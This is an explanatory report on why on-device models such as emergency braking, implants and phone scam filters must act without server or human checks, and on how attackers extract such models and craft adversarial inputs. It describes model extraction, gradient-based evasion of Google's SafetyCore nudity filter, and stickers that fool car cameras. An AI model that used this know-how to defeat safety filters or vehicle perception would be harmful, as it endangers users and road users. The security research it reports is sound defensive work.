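# On-device models that must act before a server or a person can check them

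## Why some decisions cannot wait for a server or a person

Some machines have to act on their sensor readings before a server or a person can check them. The most common example is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. An implanted defibrillator shocks a heart in a lethal rhythm, an insulin pump changes its dose while the wearer sleeps, and some phones warn of a scam while the caller is still talking. In each case the decision comes from software inside the device, part of which may be a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules an engineer wrote.

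When a car with automatic emergency braking (AEB) is doing 100 km/h on a main road and a vehicle is standing still in its lane, radar and cameras measure the gap and how fast it is closing. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US road-safety regulator's rule making AEB compulsory, describes how the car should then warn the driver, and brake by itself if the driver does nothing or add force if the driver brakes too gently. The whole sequence lasts a few seconds at most.

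Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is now common. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States. The compulsory standard is stricter and is taking longer. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving its deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, arguing that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

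### Terms

An *on-device model* is a model that runs on hardware in its user's or owner's possession, such as a car, an implant or a phone. The alternative to letting it decide is *escalation*, which means passing the decision to a server, a larger model or a person before acting. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, gives the usual reasons for keeping the model local: private data stays on the device, answers come sooner, and the function still works when the connection is lost. Whether escalation is possible depends on the *time budget*, the longest delay between sensing and acting that still lets the action work.

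A device can make two kinds of error. A *false action* is one that nothing called for, such as braking for an obstacle that is not there. A *missed action* is a failure to act when the device should have. Most measures that reduce one kind of error increase the other, so a designer cannot just program a car to brake whenever there is doubt.

Keeping the model on the device also puts it within reach of whoever holds the device. *Extraction* means recovering the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or a working copy of the model. Huang and colleagues describe attackers doing this by reverse engineering or by dumping the device's memory. A *crafted input*, or adversarial example, is designed to make a model give the answer an attacker wants.

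Broken devices are easier to handle. NHTSA proposed that an AEB system must alert the driver to any malfunction that leaves it below the required performance, and a system with a doubtful reading can warn instead of braking. It is much harder to handle a working device whose model is wrong with high confidence, whether by accident or because someone deliberately caused the error, because no fault light comes on and nothing inside the model marks the decision as one to escalate.

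### What a delay costs at 100 km/h

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 m every second. It travels 2.8 m during a 100 ms network round trip and 278 m during a ten-second review by a person.

The 2.8 m looks trivial until one works out what it does to a car that has no distance to spare. Suppose the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, here about 48 m. If the car starts braking exactly 48 m from the stopped vehicle, it halts just short of it. If it starts a time *t* later, it has used up *vt* metres at full speed, and it reaches the obstacle still moving at

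√(2 × *a* × *v* × *t*).

If braking starts 100 ms late, a near miss becomes a crash at 24 km/h. The impact speed is about 15 km/h for a delay of 37 ms and 54 km/h for half a second. Because impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, the first tenth of a second adds the most speed and each further tenth adds less. If the delay exceeds about 1.7 seconds, the car hits the obstacle before it starts braking.

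Deciding sooner to make up for the delay means relying on a less certain forecast, since the driver has more time to brake or steer away. The forecast is only slightly less certain for a decision made 2.8 m further out, but a decision made 278 m further out is close to worthless. A car that requested human review that early would do so for almost every slower vehicle on the road. Human review takes so much longer than AEB allows that no plausible improvement in staffing or software would close the gap. The case against waiting for a server is less clear-cut.

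### Mobile networks on average and at their worst

Average network delays are short enough that relying on a server can seem practical. ISPreview's *Ofcom Study Examines UK Speed and Coverage* (2025), citing research by the communications regulator Ofcom, gives average response times on British networks of 15 to 21 ms on 5G and 18 to 23 ms on 4G. A car at 100 km/h travels about half a metre in that time. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a mean round trip of 46.7 ms on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg, with a standard deviation of 10 ms. At the same speed, a car travels 1.3 m during the mean round trip.

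Other users have longer delays. *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (Rizvi, Heidemann and Plonka, 2025) measured millions of phones from the servers of a global content delivery network and found a median delay of around 50 ms in all four countries studied. But for around 15% of devices in the US and India, even the lowest recorded delay was above 100 ms, compared with under 5% of devices in Germany and Spain.

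Most of these figures also come from exchanges that carry very little data. To judge whether the shape ahead is a stopped van, a server needs a camera image, which contains far more. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured the difference on driving loops in Minneapolis by sending a test car's sensor data over commercial 5G to a server in the same area. A round trip with very little data took about 37 ms. With the raw feed from one front camera, the median frame took 73.5 ms to cross the network one way, and 8.7% of frames took more than 500 ms.

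Compression solved most of that problem. With a modern video format, only 0.49% of frames took longer than 100 ms, including encoding and decoding. Adding the two side cameras needed to see the neighbouring lanes raised the share to 13% under the same streaming protocol. Laser scanner data was far too slow, with a median delay of 2 seconds even after the team had thinned it out.

At 30 frames a second, half a percent averages one late frame roughly every seven seconds. The late frames cluster, so a server can't skip them as it could if they were spread evenly. During one drop in throughput with the three-camera feed, Fezeu and colleagues saw the delay climb from 0.1 to 4 seconds, and such episodes could last more than 30 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers 111 m in 4 seconds, more than twice its stopping distance.

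Movement causes some of the clustering. A car keeps switching from one mast to the next, and in Minneapolis the frame delay rose by about 86% during a typical switch. *TARMM* (2026) found the same effect on an indoor 5G network, where 1% of round trips took longer than 40 ms when the phone was at rest and longer than 124 ms when it was moving through the building.

Crowding does the rest. Parsa, Han and Choi (2026), in *Can the Cloud Drive?*, modelled what would happen if cars in New York sent their driving decisions to shared servers. In their model the average wait for a turn to upload is

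(*D*/*C*) × *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*),

where *D*/*C* is the time one frame would take on an empty cell and *ρ* is the share of the cell's capacity in use. At half load a car waits one frame's worth of time. At 90% load it waits nine, and at 99% it waits ninety-nine. A cell fills up when many connected cars crowd into it, and crowded roads are also where a driver is likely to meet a stationary queue, so the network may well be slowest where AEB has the most to do.

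There is still an economic case for running driving models in the cloud. Parsa and colleagues estimate that running the largest ones on board costs up to $8,500 per vehicle per year, for hardware that sits idle about 95% of the day in a private car. On 2025 servers, such a model needs about 145 ms to compute, before any network delay, and they expect faster chips to reduce this to under 100 ms around 2027. But they allow only 100 ms for the entire loop in immediate control. They allow 300 ms for a slower tier only if the car keeps an onboard fallback for sudden events, so even their calculation, which is sympathetic to the cloud, leaves last-moment decisions in the car.

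The more often a link carries decisions, the smaller the share of late messages a designer can ignore. The 5G Automotive Association, an industry body, wants a remote driver's commands to be sent every 20 ms and to arrive within 20 ms, with 99.999% reliability. *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks* (2026) calculates that no 5G configuration meets this requirement when the control centre is reachable only through the internet, because the internet leg alone can take over 50 ms, compared with about 2 ms for the radio. At 99% reliability, the same link nearly meets the 20 ms limit. But at fifty commands a second, one command would then be late every two seconds on average, compared with about one every half hour at 99.999%.

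Trials of remote driving by a person have reached opposite conclusions. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026), which reports tests at an Italian site, judged remote driving feasible with a total delay of 162 to 178 ms. Short-range roadside radio gave the best results, while cellular links were slower and more variable. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) measured a median delay of 498 ms for the full loop on commercial 5G, with the vehicle standing still. The shorter delay may well be acceptable for guiding a car slowly around roadworks, but in a last-second stop from 100 km/h it would add nearly 5 m to the stopping distance.

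A device also needs a connection to reach a server, and it does not always have one. Ofcom's *Mobile Matters* (2025) reports a 96 to 98% success rate for 5G connections in Britain, depending on the type of network. Ofcom's *Connected Nations update* (2026) reports good 4G from all operators on 84% of the country's land area, and from at least one on 96%. Coverage is better on roads than in open country, but Auto Express' *4G and 5G mobile signal boost* reports that 2% of A and B roads had no 4G in 2025, and that just over two thirds had it from all four networks. Satellites do not reliably cover the gaps. In *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), a test vehicle lost its OneWeb link for more than 20 seconds when it turned, while its Starlink link was intermittent.

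### Five time budgets

The other devices have more time than a car, and different people around them. The times below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Decision | Time budget | Who can intervene in time | What decides today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Under 2 seconds to impact, about 0.1 s for each decision | The driver, if already reacting; otherwise nobody | Learned models recognise objects; mostly fixed rules trigger the brakes |
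| Shock from an implanted defibrillator | About 10 to 20 seconds, with survival less likely each minute after that | A bystander with an external defibrillator, after a missed shock; nobody, before a wrong one | Fixed rules on heart rate and signal shape |
| Insulin pump dose | Minutes; a new glucose reading arrives about every 5 minutes and a dose works for hours | The user, if awake; a bystander who hears the alarm; a server, while the link holds | Mostly fixed control formulas, adjusted to the user |
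| Card or instant payment | A second or two for a card, about 10 seconds for an instant transfer | A server, which normally makes the decision; the user, if the bank asks for confirmation | Learned scoring plus fixed rules, mostly on servers |
| Scam call | Minutes, until the victim gives away a code or sends money | The user; a bystander within earshot; a server, if the phone sends it the conversation | Learned models on some phones |

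Of the car, the implanted defibrillator and the insulin pump, only the car has too little time to consult a server. Ten seconds would be enough for the defibrillator to do so over almost any working network, but it cannot count on having one. It usually connects through a bedside monitor or a phone, and the patient may collapse far from either. The patient has probably fainted and cannot help. An insulin pump has minutes, but at three in the morning it may have no connection and no one awake to respond.

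For scam calls, the obstacle is mostly privacy. A server could analyse the conversation fast enough, but people would have to be willing to send it all their calls. Coverage also matters, because people use their phones while travelling. Ofcom (2026) tested mobile service along British railway lines against a modest standard that included a response within 50 ms, and the four networks met it on only 17 to 42% of segments.

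The last column matters for the attacks because crafted inputs, in the usual sense, work on learned models. They therefore bear most directly on the car's object recognition and the phone that listens for scams. The implant and the pump run rules and formulas, so they have no trained classifier to fool, although a false sensor signal can still mislead a fixed rule. Payment models are learned, but most of the scoring runs on the servers of banks and card networks, where a customer has no copy of the model to extract.

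## What an attacker gains by extracting the model

Anyone who buys a phone or a car gets a copy of the models inside, often the same ones that other buyers of the product have. An attacker can therefore study their own device for as long as they like before approaching the victim's.

The attacker first obtains the model, as a file or from the device's memory, and converts it into a form that yields gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the answer. They then search offline for a crafted input, which they must finally get in front of a real sensor. On phones, every step before the last has become fairly easy. Most of the published attacks that researchers have tried on production cars failed at the last step.

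### Getting the model off the device

Phone apps usually keep a model in a file that a standard, open-source program reads when the app runs. These files have recognisable formats, so an attacker can often find one by scanning the app's contents. Developers can encrypt the file, but the phone has to decrypt it before running the model. Huang and colleagues list several tools that copy the model out of memory at that moment. Attackers can also work out a model's structure from the phone's power consumption or use of the processor's cache. Custom encryption and unusual software still make it hard to recover the complete model.

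Some developers compile the network into machine code, which leaves no model file to find. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used language models to help turn such programs back into networks. In tests on 96 compiled programs based on 12 common networks, it recovered 88 almost exactly. The other eight used quantisation, which stores the weights as small whole numbers to save memory, and their recovered copies averaged 72% accuracy on their first answer. The language model was used mainly to identify which mathematical operation a stretch of machine code performs. The best earlier tool needed a separately trained classifier for each version of the compiler. Language models have become much better at software work since then, so this step is probably even easier now.

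Car computers are harder to get into, although researchers have broken into Tesla's more than once. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how the lab gained full control of the driver-assistance computer in a Model S. Its researchers found the computer's software stored without encryption, including a file for the neural network that detects whether the windscreen is wet. In 2023 another team got in by disturbing a chip's supply voltage at the right instant. The announcement of their talk, the Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), lists code, user data and cryptographic keys among the things they could extract. It does not list the driving models, which it mentions only as something the hardware's security keeps from competitors.

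That break-in took skill and patience. According to Keysight (2024), a maker of test equipment, the team needed several months just to tune the circuit that produced the voltage pulse. Reading the contents afterwards can be quick. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025) relays a Washington Post account of an outside researcher who opened a forensic copy of an Autopilot unit on a laptop and within minutes found crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. The researcher recovered crash data rather than model weights, but the case suggests that extracting the contents takes most of the effort. An attacker has to do that work only once, and can then use the copy against every car that runs the same model.

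### What a gradient does

Training a model means calculating a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The gradient gives the direction of adjustment. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the input. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains that this gradient shows how to change a picture to make the model's answer as wrong as possible.

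A little arithmetic shows why this is so powerful. Let *g*ᵢ be the gradient for the *i*-th number in the image, and suppose the attacker may change each number by at most *ε*. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each *g*ᵢ times the change made to that number. The attacker gets the largest rise by moving every number in the direction of its own gradient, which gives

*ε* × (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … + |*g*ₙ|).

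A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the loss has a gradient of size 0.001 with respect to each number. If an attacker changes every number by 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss, the loss rises by about 1.5. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the loss by about 0.004. The two pictures look about equally clean to a person, but the crafted one shifts the loss nearly 400 times as much. Real networks are not linear, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

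An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one number in the input at a time and watching the score. For this image, that takes about 150,000 queries per step. More efficient methods need far fewer, but still enough for a server's operator to notice. The operator can cap the number of queries, charge for them, or block an account that keeps sending almost identical pictures. With an extracted copy, computing each gradient takes little more computation than running the model a few times, and no log records the failed attempts, so the defender may see nothing until the finished input arrives.

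Part of this advantage comes from owning the device, with or without extraction, because nobody counts how many pictures a person shows to their own phone. Huang and colleagues describe attackers who recorded an app's answers and trained a substitute model on them. Many apps contain a lightly retrained version of a public network, and another group fooled 38 of 53 such apps by working from the public original. So the useful comparison is between an attacker who has the exact model and one who has a similar model.

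### REOM and the comparison with lookalike models

Phone software normally runs a model only forwards, from input to answer, and cannot calculate gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), Zhou, Gao and colleagues present REOM, a tool that converts on-device models into a form that allows gradient calculation. They searched 173,905 Android apps published in 2021 and 2022 and extracted 244 models. Existing tools converted 16 of them, while REOM converted 226 (92.6%). It failed on the other 18, which contained operations with no standard equivalent. In most cases, the converted model's outputs differed from the original's by less than a thousandth of their range.

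The team then attacked nine image classifiers in two ways. For the white-box attack, they crafted images on the converted copy and gave them to the original phone model. For comparison, they crafted images on a similar public model that they had trained further on the same task. This second method, called a transfer attack, counts as black-box because it doesn't use the target's weights. Both attacks started only from pictures that the phone model had classified correctly.

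The paper's headline success rates are 89.03% for the white-box attack and 10.23% for the transfer attack. Both figures come from one of the nine models, a general object classifier, and the white-box attack's changes were a hundred times smaller than the transfer attack's. The full results for the same attack algorithm give a fairer comparison.

| Size of change allowed | Attacker's aim | Success with the converted copy, across nine models | Success with a lookalike |
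|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Any wrong answer | 0.6–89% | 0–5% |
| 1.0 | Any wrong answer | 96–100% | 2–41% |
| 1.0 | One chosen wrong answer | 72–100% | 0–11% |

At the smallest size, having the exact model rather than a lookalike helped the attacker a great deal on some classifiers and hardly at all on others. At the larger size, attacks using the exact model nearly always succeeded, and they did much better than attacks using the lookalike on every classifier. The exact model helped most when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, a goal for which the lookalike was almost useless.

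The apps that Zhou and colleagues worked with are now about five years old, but researchers still use the approach. Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer tool that also reconstructs the code an app uses to prepare its inputs. Defenders have concentrated on preventing theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about a third of those on attacks dealt with crafted inputs, while none of those on defences did. Half of the defence papers aimed to protect the model as intellectual property. Defences against crafted inputs do exist, since researchers have studied such inputs extensively for models in general, but the review suggests that little of that work has addressed models on devices.

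### SafetyCore

The Zhou team gave its crafted images directly to the models. Guyomard and colleagues, at the French company Skyld AI, sent theirs through an app that people use every day. They targeted SafetyCore, a system service that Google introduced on Android phones in November 2024. Google Messages uses it to detect nudity in pictures, and blurs those pictures and shows a warning. All of this happens on the phone so that private pictures never go to a server.

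Working with a Pixel 6, the team found the model among the service's downloaded files, with no encryption to get past. They converted it with REOM. Google had quantised the weights, but a quantised file also has to contain the numbers needed to interpret it. If *q* is the stored whole number, *s* a scale and *z* an offset, the original weight is approximately

*s* × (*q* − *z*).

Quantisation therefore offered no protection, and the team saw no significant difference in behaviour between the rebuilt model and the original.

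The team still had to work out what the model's outputs meant. The model took a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and produced four numbers. At least one number was above 0.5 for explicit pictures, and all four were below 0.5 for harmless ones. From this and the form of the last layer, the team guessed how Google had trained the model, and they used that guess to choose the loss for the attack.

They then altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone through Google Messages. The app blurred all three and displayed its warning. The team say the same procedure with the opposite goal would make an explicit picture arrive without a blur, but for ethical reasons they do not show an example. They therefore published evidence only of false blurs, but the reverse attack would very plausibly work too, since the attacker controls the same pixels and follows the same gradient.

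The crafted picture was easy to deliver because it reached the model as a file. The team saved their pictures in a lossless format, because JPEG compression would have removed part of the crafted change. An app could recompress every picture it receives, but an attacker who knew this could include recompression when testing the picture beforehand. A model update would be a bigger obstacle, and Guyomard and colleagues accept that it may stop crafted pictures from working. Until then, they argue, a sender can defeat the filter on any Android phone, because all of them share the same model.

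### Who wants a false action and who wants a missed one

Someone who sends unwanted explicit pictures wants a nudity filter to miss them. Making the filter act on harmless pictures would do little more than annoy people or persuade them to turn it off. Scam detection is similar, since a scammer earns money only if the phone gives no warning.

With cars, it is easier to think of someone who would profit from unnecessary braking than from a failure to brake. An attacker could make a car brake for nothing to stage a collision for the insurance money, rob the vehicle, or damage the manufacturer's reputation. Preventing a car from braking does nothing unless the car is heading for an obstacle and the driver isn't paying attention. That would mainly appeal to someone who wants to hurt people, and there are simpler ways to do that.

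Causing a false action also tends to be harder than preventing a correct one. An attacker can hide a pedestrian with any wrong answer, but needs a particular wrong answer to make the model detect one that isn't there, and Zhou and colleagues found lookalike models nearly useless for that. On a public road, however, the attacker does not have to keep the change faint. A fake sign can cover a whole poster, as long as it looks unremarkable to people driving past.

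### Traffic signs and production cars

The largest test on production cars gave mostly negative results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four recent car models sold by leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods (RP2, SIB and FTE) that use printed stickers to stop a camera system from recognising a sign. They designed the stickers using public recognition models, without access to the cars' own, and drove towards the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun. They tested 30 combinations of method, public model, car and sign, three times each.

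In 28 of the 30 combinations, the sticker never worked. In the other two, which involved the same car, the sticker hid a stop sign in all three runs, but no sticker hid a speed-limit sign from that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers. FTE had previously fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four of these vehicles.

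Part of the explanation is that some cars keep signs in memory. The team showed each car a sign for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as though the sign were there. Because one reading is enough for such a car to store a sign, a sticker on a real sign has to fool the camera throughout the approach, while a fake sign has to fool it only once.

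Suppose the approach contains *m* separate chances to read the sign, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability *x*. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, which happens with probability *x*ᵐ, while a fake sign has to succeed only once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. If *x* is 50% and there are five chances, hiding works about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. The memory therefore defends well against missed signs but makes false ones more dangerous.

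Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to recalculate how well the three methods hide a stop sign. They printed the stickers and photographed them outdoors from up to 30 m away, but used academic recognition models instead of the cars' own. "Per frame" below is the average success in single images, and "whole approach" takes the memory into account.

| Hiding method | White-box, per frame | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, per frame | Transfer, whole approach |
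|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Extracting the model does not guarantee that a physical attack will work, because an attacker with perfect knowledge of the model can still fail at some distances. The white-box RP2 sticker worked in every frame taken from 25 to 30 m away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 m. Only SIB had a high white-box success rate over the whole approach. RP2 and FTE did worse in the white-box test than in the transfer test, but the two tests used different target models, so this does not show that knowing the weights is a handicap.

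These methods do not account for the memory. An attacker with a car's own model could optimise one sticker for the whole approach and check the result offline before printing it, so the low figures for RP2 and FTE offer limited reassurance. Extraction matters less for fake signs because the transfer attack already works well. SIB's fake stop signs succeeded over the whole approach 87.6% of the time with white-box access and 64.2% without it.

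### Studying a Tesla's software to fool its cameras

Wang and colleagues did not extract a model from any of their cars, so we can't tell from their trials how many of the 28 failures would have been successes with an extracted model. Keen Lab's 2019 work comes closer to testing this. Its researchers used their control of one Tesla's computer to study how the car's software recognised rain and lane markings, then attacked both functions from outside the car. They stress that neither attack requires breaking into the target car.

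Tencent's Keen Security Lab turned on a Tesla's wipers by showing the camera a crafted image. It also put small stickers on the road to attack lane detection. According to Pandaily's *Tencent Keen Security Lab Proves Tesla Autopilot Can be Tricked*, three inconspicuous squares were enough to make Autopilot detect a lane that was not there, and Keen Lab reported that this could lead the car into oncoming traffic.

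Tesla disputed how much this mattered. The researchers had displayed the wiper image on a television placed directly in front of the windscreen, and Tesla said that drivers do not encounter this. That objection seems fair. On the lane stickers, the South China Morning Post quotes Tesla as saying that the driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to. Here Tesla concedes that the camera system could be fooled and relies on the driver to correct it.

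The experiment shows that studying a car's software can produce a physical attack that works from outside the car. But Keen Lab describes only one test car, with software from 2018, so we can only infer that the same stickers would fool another car of that kind. Both functions relied on cameras alone, and the experiment is not evidence that the same approach would trigger or suppress emergency braking in a current car.

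Tests on real vehicles are uncommon. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) surveyed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors and recognition systems of autonomous vehicles. Most used recorded data or simulations, only some included physical trials, and very few attacked several sensors at once. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also calls the lack of evidence from real vehicle hardware a critical gap. In the survey, black-box attacks were mostly against cameras, while attacks on radar and laser scanners usually assumed full knowledge of the model. Extracting the model may therefore be more useful to someone attacking radar or laser scanners, although they would also need specialised equipment to send false signals.

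### Flashing lights

Some inputs cause errors even though nobody crafted them to. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) looked into 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause, but the team wanted to know whether the flashing lights also disrupted the car's object recognition. They fitted ordinary cars with emergency lights bought online and filmed them with the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems, including those of a Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer.

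They ran the footage through four publicly available object detectors. In the Tesla footage, the detectors detected a car with more than 90% confidence while the lights were off. When the lights were flashing, the confidence of three detectors repeatedly dropped below 40%. One detector scored the car 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The effect was strongest in the dark, and tracking software, which follows objects from one frame to the next, did not fill the gaps in detection.

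The study used cameras from commercial products but not detectors from them, so, as Feldman and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that a Tesla's own model would stop detecting the vehicle. But when they reported their findings to NHTSA, the regulator replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to emergency lights. Tesla replied that its bug bounty programme did not cover deliberate changes to a car's surroundings.

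The team also built a partial remedy that runs fast enough for a car. They added a second detector, trained on night-time images with flashing lights, and combined its results with the original's. This raised average confidence by 0.20 on two of the detectors they tested, and the system could still process 30 to 50 frames a second.

An attacker could exploit the weakness by leaving a flashing light beside a dark road, or by switching one on when a particular car approaches. Neither attack requires the weights, or even knowing which model the car runs. Encrypting the model would not prevent these attacks, and replacing a leaked model would help only if the new one could handle flashing lights.

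## Deciding when to brake

An AEB system repeats the same steps many times a second and brakes only if every step indicates a crash.

### From sensor reading to brake command

A learned model first searches each camera image for vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, and gives each one a position and a confidence score. Radar, if the car has it, measures distance and closing speed directly. A tracking program then links detections across successive images, so that a blurred shape in one frame and a sharper one in the next are treated as one object with a position and a speed. It also smooths out jitter and keeps tracking the object if the detector misses it for a frame or two.

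Next, the system predicts where the object and the car will be over the next second or two, usually by assuming that neither will change its motion much. If the predicted paths meet, it calculates the *time to collision*, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 80 km/h towards a stationary van 40 m away has a time to collision of 1.8 seconds.

The car then warns the driver with a sound and a visual signal, and brakes if the driver does too little. To test how the car helps a driver who brakes too gently, NHTSA has a robot press the pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²). The AEB system has to supply the rest of the braking.

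Most of this chain is arithmetic and fixed rules. A crafted input enters at the first step, and the later steps work on whatever the detector reports. If the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, at a believable position in several images, the later steps compute a track, a predicted path and a time to collision, just as they would for a real pedestrian.

### The last moment to brake

Dividing the stopping distance *v*²/2*a* by the speed *v* gives the time to collision at which full braking, at deceleration *a*, must begin:

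*v*/(2*a*).

No car brakes fully the instant a sensor registers something. The computer has to process the image and the brakes have to build up pressure. During a total delay *T* the car covers another *vT* metres, so the last moment to decide comes at a time to collision of

*v*/(2*a*) + *T*.

The table uses the same hard braking as before, 8 m/s², and assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds for illustration.

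| Speed | Stopping distance | Last moment, without delay | Last moment, with 0.3 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 7.7 m | 0.69 s | 0.99 s |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 1.39 s | 1.69 s |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 1.74 s | 2.04 s |

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, the same formula works with the closing speed in place of *v*. Apart from the delay, a car closing twice as fast has to predict twice as far into the future.

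Predictions get better as the crash gets closer, partly because errors have less time to grow. Suppose the tracker misjudges a pedestrian's sideways speed by 0.5 m/s. A forecast made 1.39 seconds before the crash would be off by 0.7 m, enough to wrongly place someone at the kerb in the lane, but one made 0.69 seconds before would be off by only 0.35 m.

The driver also runs out of ways to avoid the crash. To steer around a stopped car, a driver has to move sideways by about a car's width, say 1.8 m. At a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², that takes √(2 × 1.8/5), or about 0.85 seconds, at any speed. Ignoring delays, a driver at 40 km/h loses the chance to swerve before the car has to brake, so by then there is little doubt that the car will crash unless it brakes. With these numbers, the last chance to swerve and the last chance to brake coincide at about 50 km/h. At 80 km/h, the car has to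 brake about half a second before the driver loses the chance to swerve, and it may be unable to distinguish a driver who is about to change lanes from one who hasn't noticed the obstacle. Above 50 km/h, therefore, AEB can prevent every crash only by sometimes braking for drivers who had the situation under control.

Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian made a version of this argument to NHTSA when they objected to a test in which two cars drive at 80 km/h, as little as 12 m apart, and the one in front brakes at up to 0.5 g. They said that to brake early enough, cars would have to look further ahead in space and time, which would reduce accuracy and so cause more false braking. Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars, added that 12 m at this speed is a gap of about half a second, while the median gap in its research data was 1.74 seconds.

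NHTSA replied that a 12 m gap at 80 km/h is already close to an imminent crash, and that one of the six 2023 car models it had tested passed all five trials of the hardest version. This is a good answer for the test, where the car in front brakes hard enough to create a real threat. It is less convincing for ordinary tailgating, where the car in front usually brakes lightly and the same early trigger could cause unnecessary braking. NHTSA left that problem to the carmakers, who it said "must determine what is a false positive and what is an actual positive".

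A maker also needs a margin, because the same system does not always brake at the same moment. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, cited tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h in which the time to collision at the start of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds (NHTSA, 2024). A car at 40 km/h that starts braking 0.15 seconds after the last moment at which it could avoid the obstacle hits it at about 19 km/h. The standard allows no contact and no second attempt, so to be sure of passing, a maker has to set the system to brake earlier than the formula gives. In its reply to petitions against the standard, NHTSA did not accept this as a reason to relax the test, but the extra margin still means deciding on a less certain forecast.

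### How certain the car has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *C*_false the cost of a false action and *C*_missed the cost of a missed one. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_false, and not braking has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_missed. Braking is the better choice when

*p* > *C*_false/(*C*_false + *C*_missed).

If braking needlessly and failing to brake for a real threat are equally bad, the car should brake when a threat is more likely than not. If failing to brake is 19 times as bad, it should brake whenever the probability of a threat is above 5%.

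A car that applied the 5% threshold all the time would be undriveable. But until the last moment, the car can look again a tenth of a second later instead of braking, and the delay does almost no harm. *C*_missed is then close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%. At the last moment, *C*_missed jumps to the harm of a crash and the threshold drops. The best policy is therefore to wait as long as possible and then act even if considerable doubt remains. Waiting limits false actions because most false alarms resolve in the meantime.

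A braking threshold can only help if *p*, the model's confidence, is roughly right. If an attacker crafts an input that pushes *p* to 99%, the car will brake at almost any threshold its maker could choose. Setting the threshold above 99% would make the car miss real obstacles in fog, at dusk or half hidden behind a parked van, because a well-calibrated model's confidence is never that high in those conditions.

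Even without an attacker, the error rate has to be extremely low, because a car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one decision in a million is wrong and triggers the brakes, the car will brake needlessly about every 28 hours of driving, or about once every four weeks for someone who drives an hour a day. If real emergencies arose once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 36 needless brakings for each justified one.

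### Confirmation over several frames

One way to reduce this rate is to require the same answer in several successive frames. If each frame is wrong with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance that *k* frames in a row are all wrong is

*e*ᵏ.

If a model makes an error on one frame in a thousand, and errors are independent between frames, requiring two frames to agree before acting lowers the error rate to one in a million. Requiring three lowers it to one in a billion. At ten decisions a second, the three-frame rule would cause a false action about once every 28,000 hours.

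Each extra frame takes a tenth of a second at this rate. If the system starts checking only at the last moment, one extra frame at 80 km/h turns a near miss into an impact at about 21 km/h, so it has to start checking earlier, when the forecast is less accurate. Requiring confirmation also means the system sometimes fails to brake when it should. A detector that finds a real obstacle in 95% of frames finds it in three frames in a row only 86% of the time. Designers can reduce these misses by requiring, say, three frames out of five, but this lets more false detections through.

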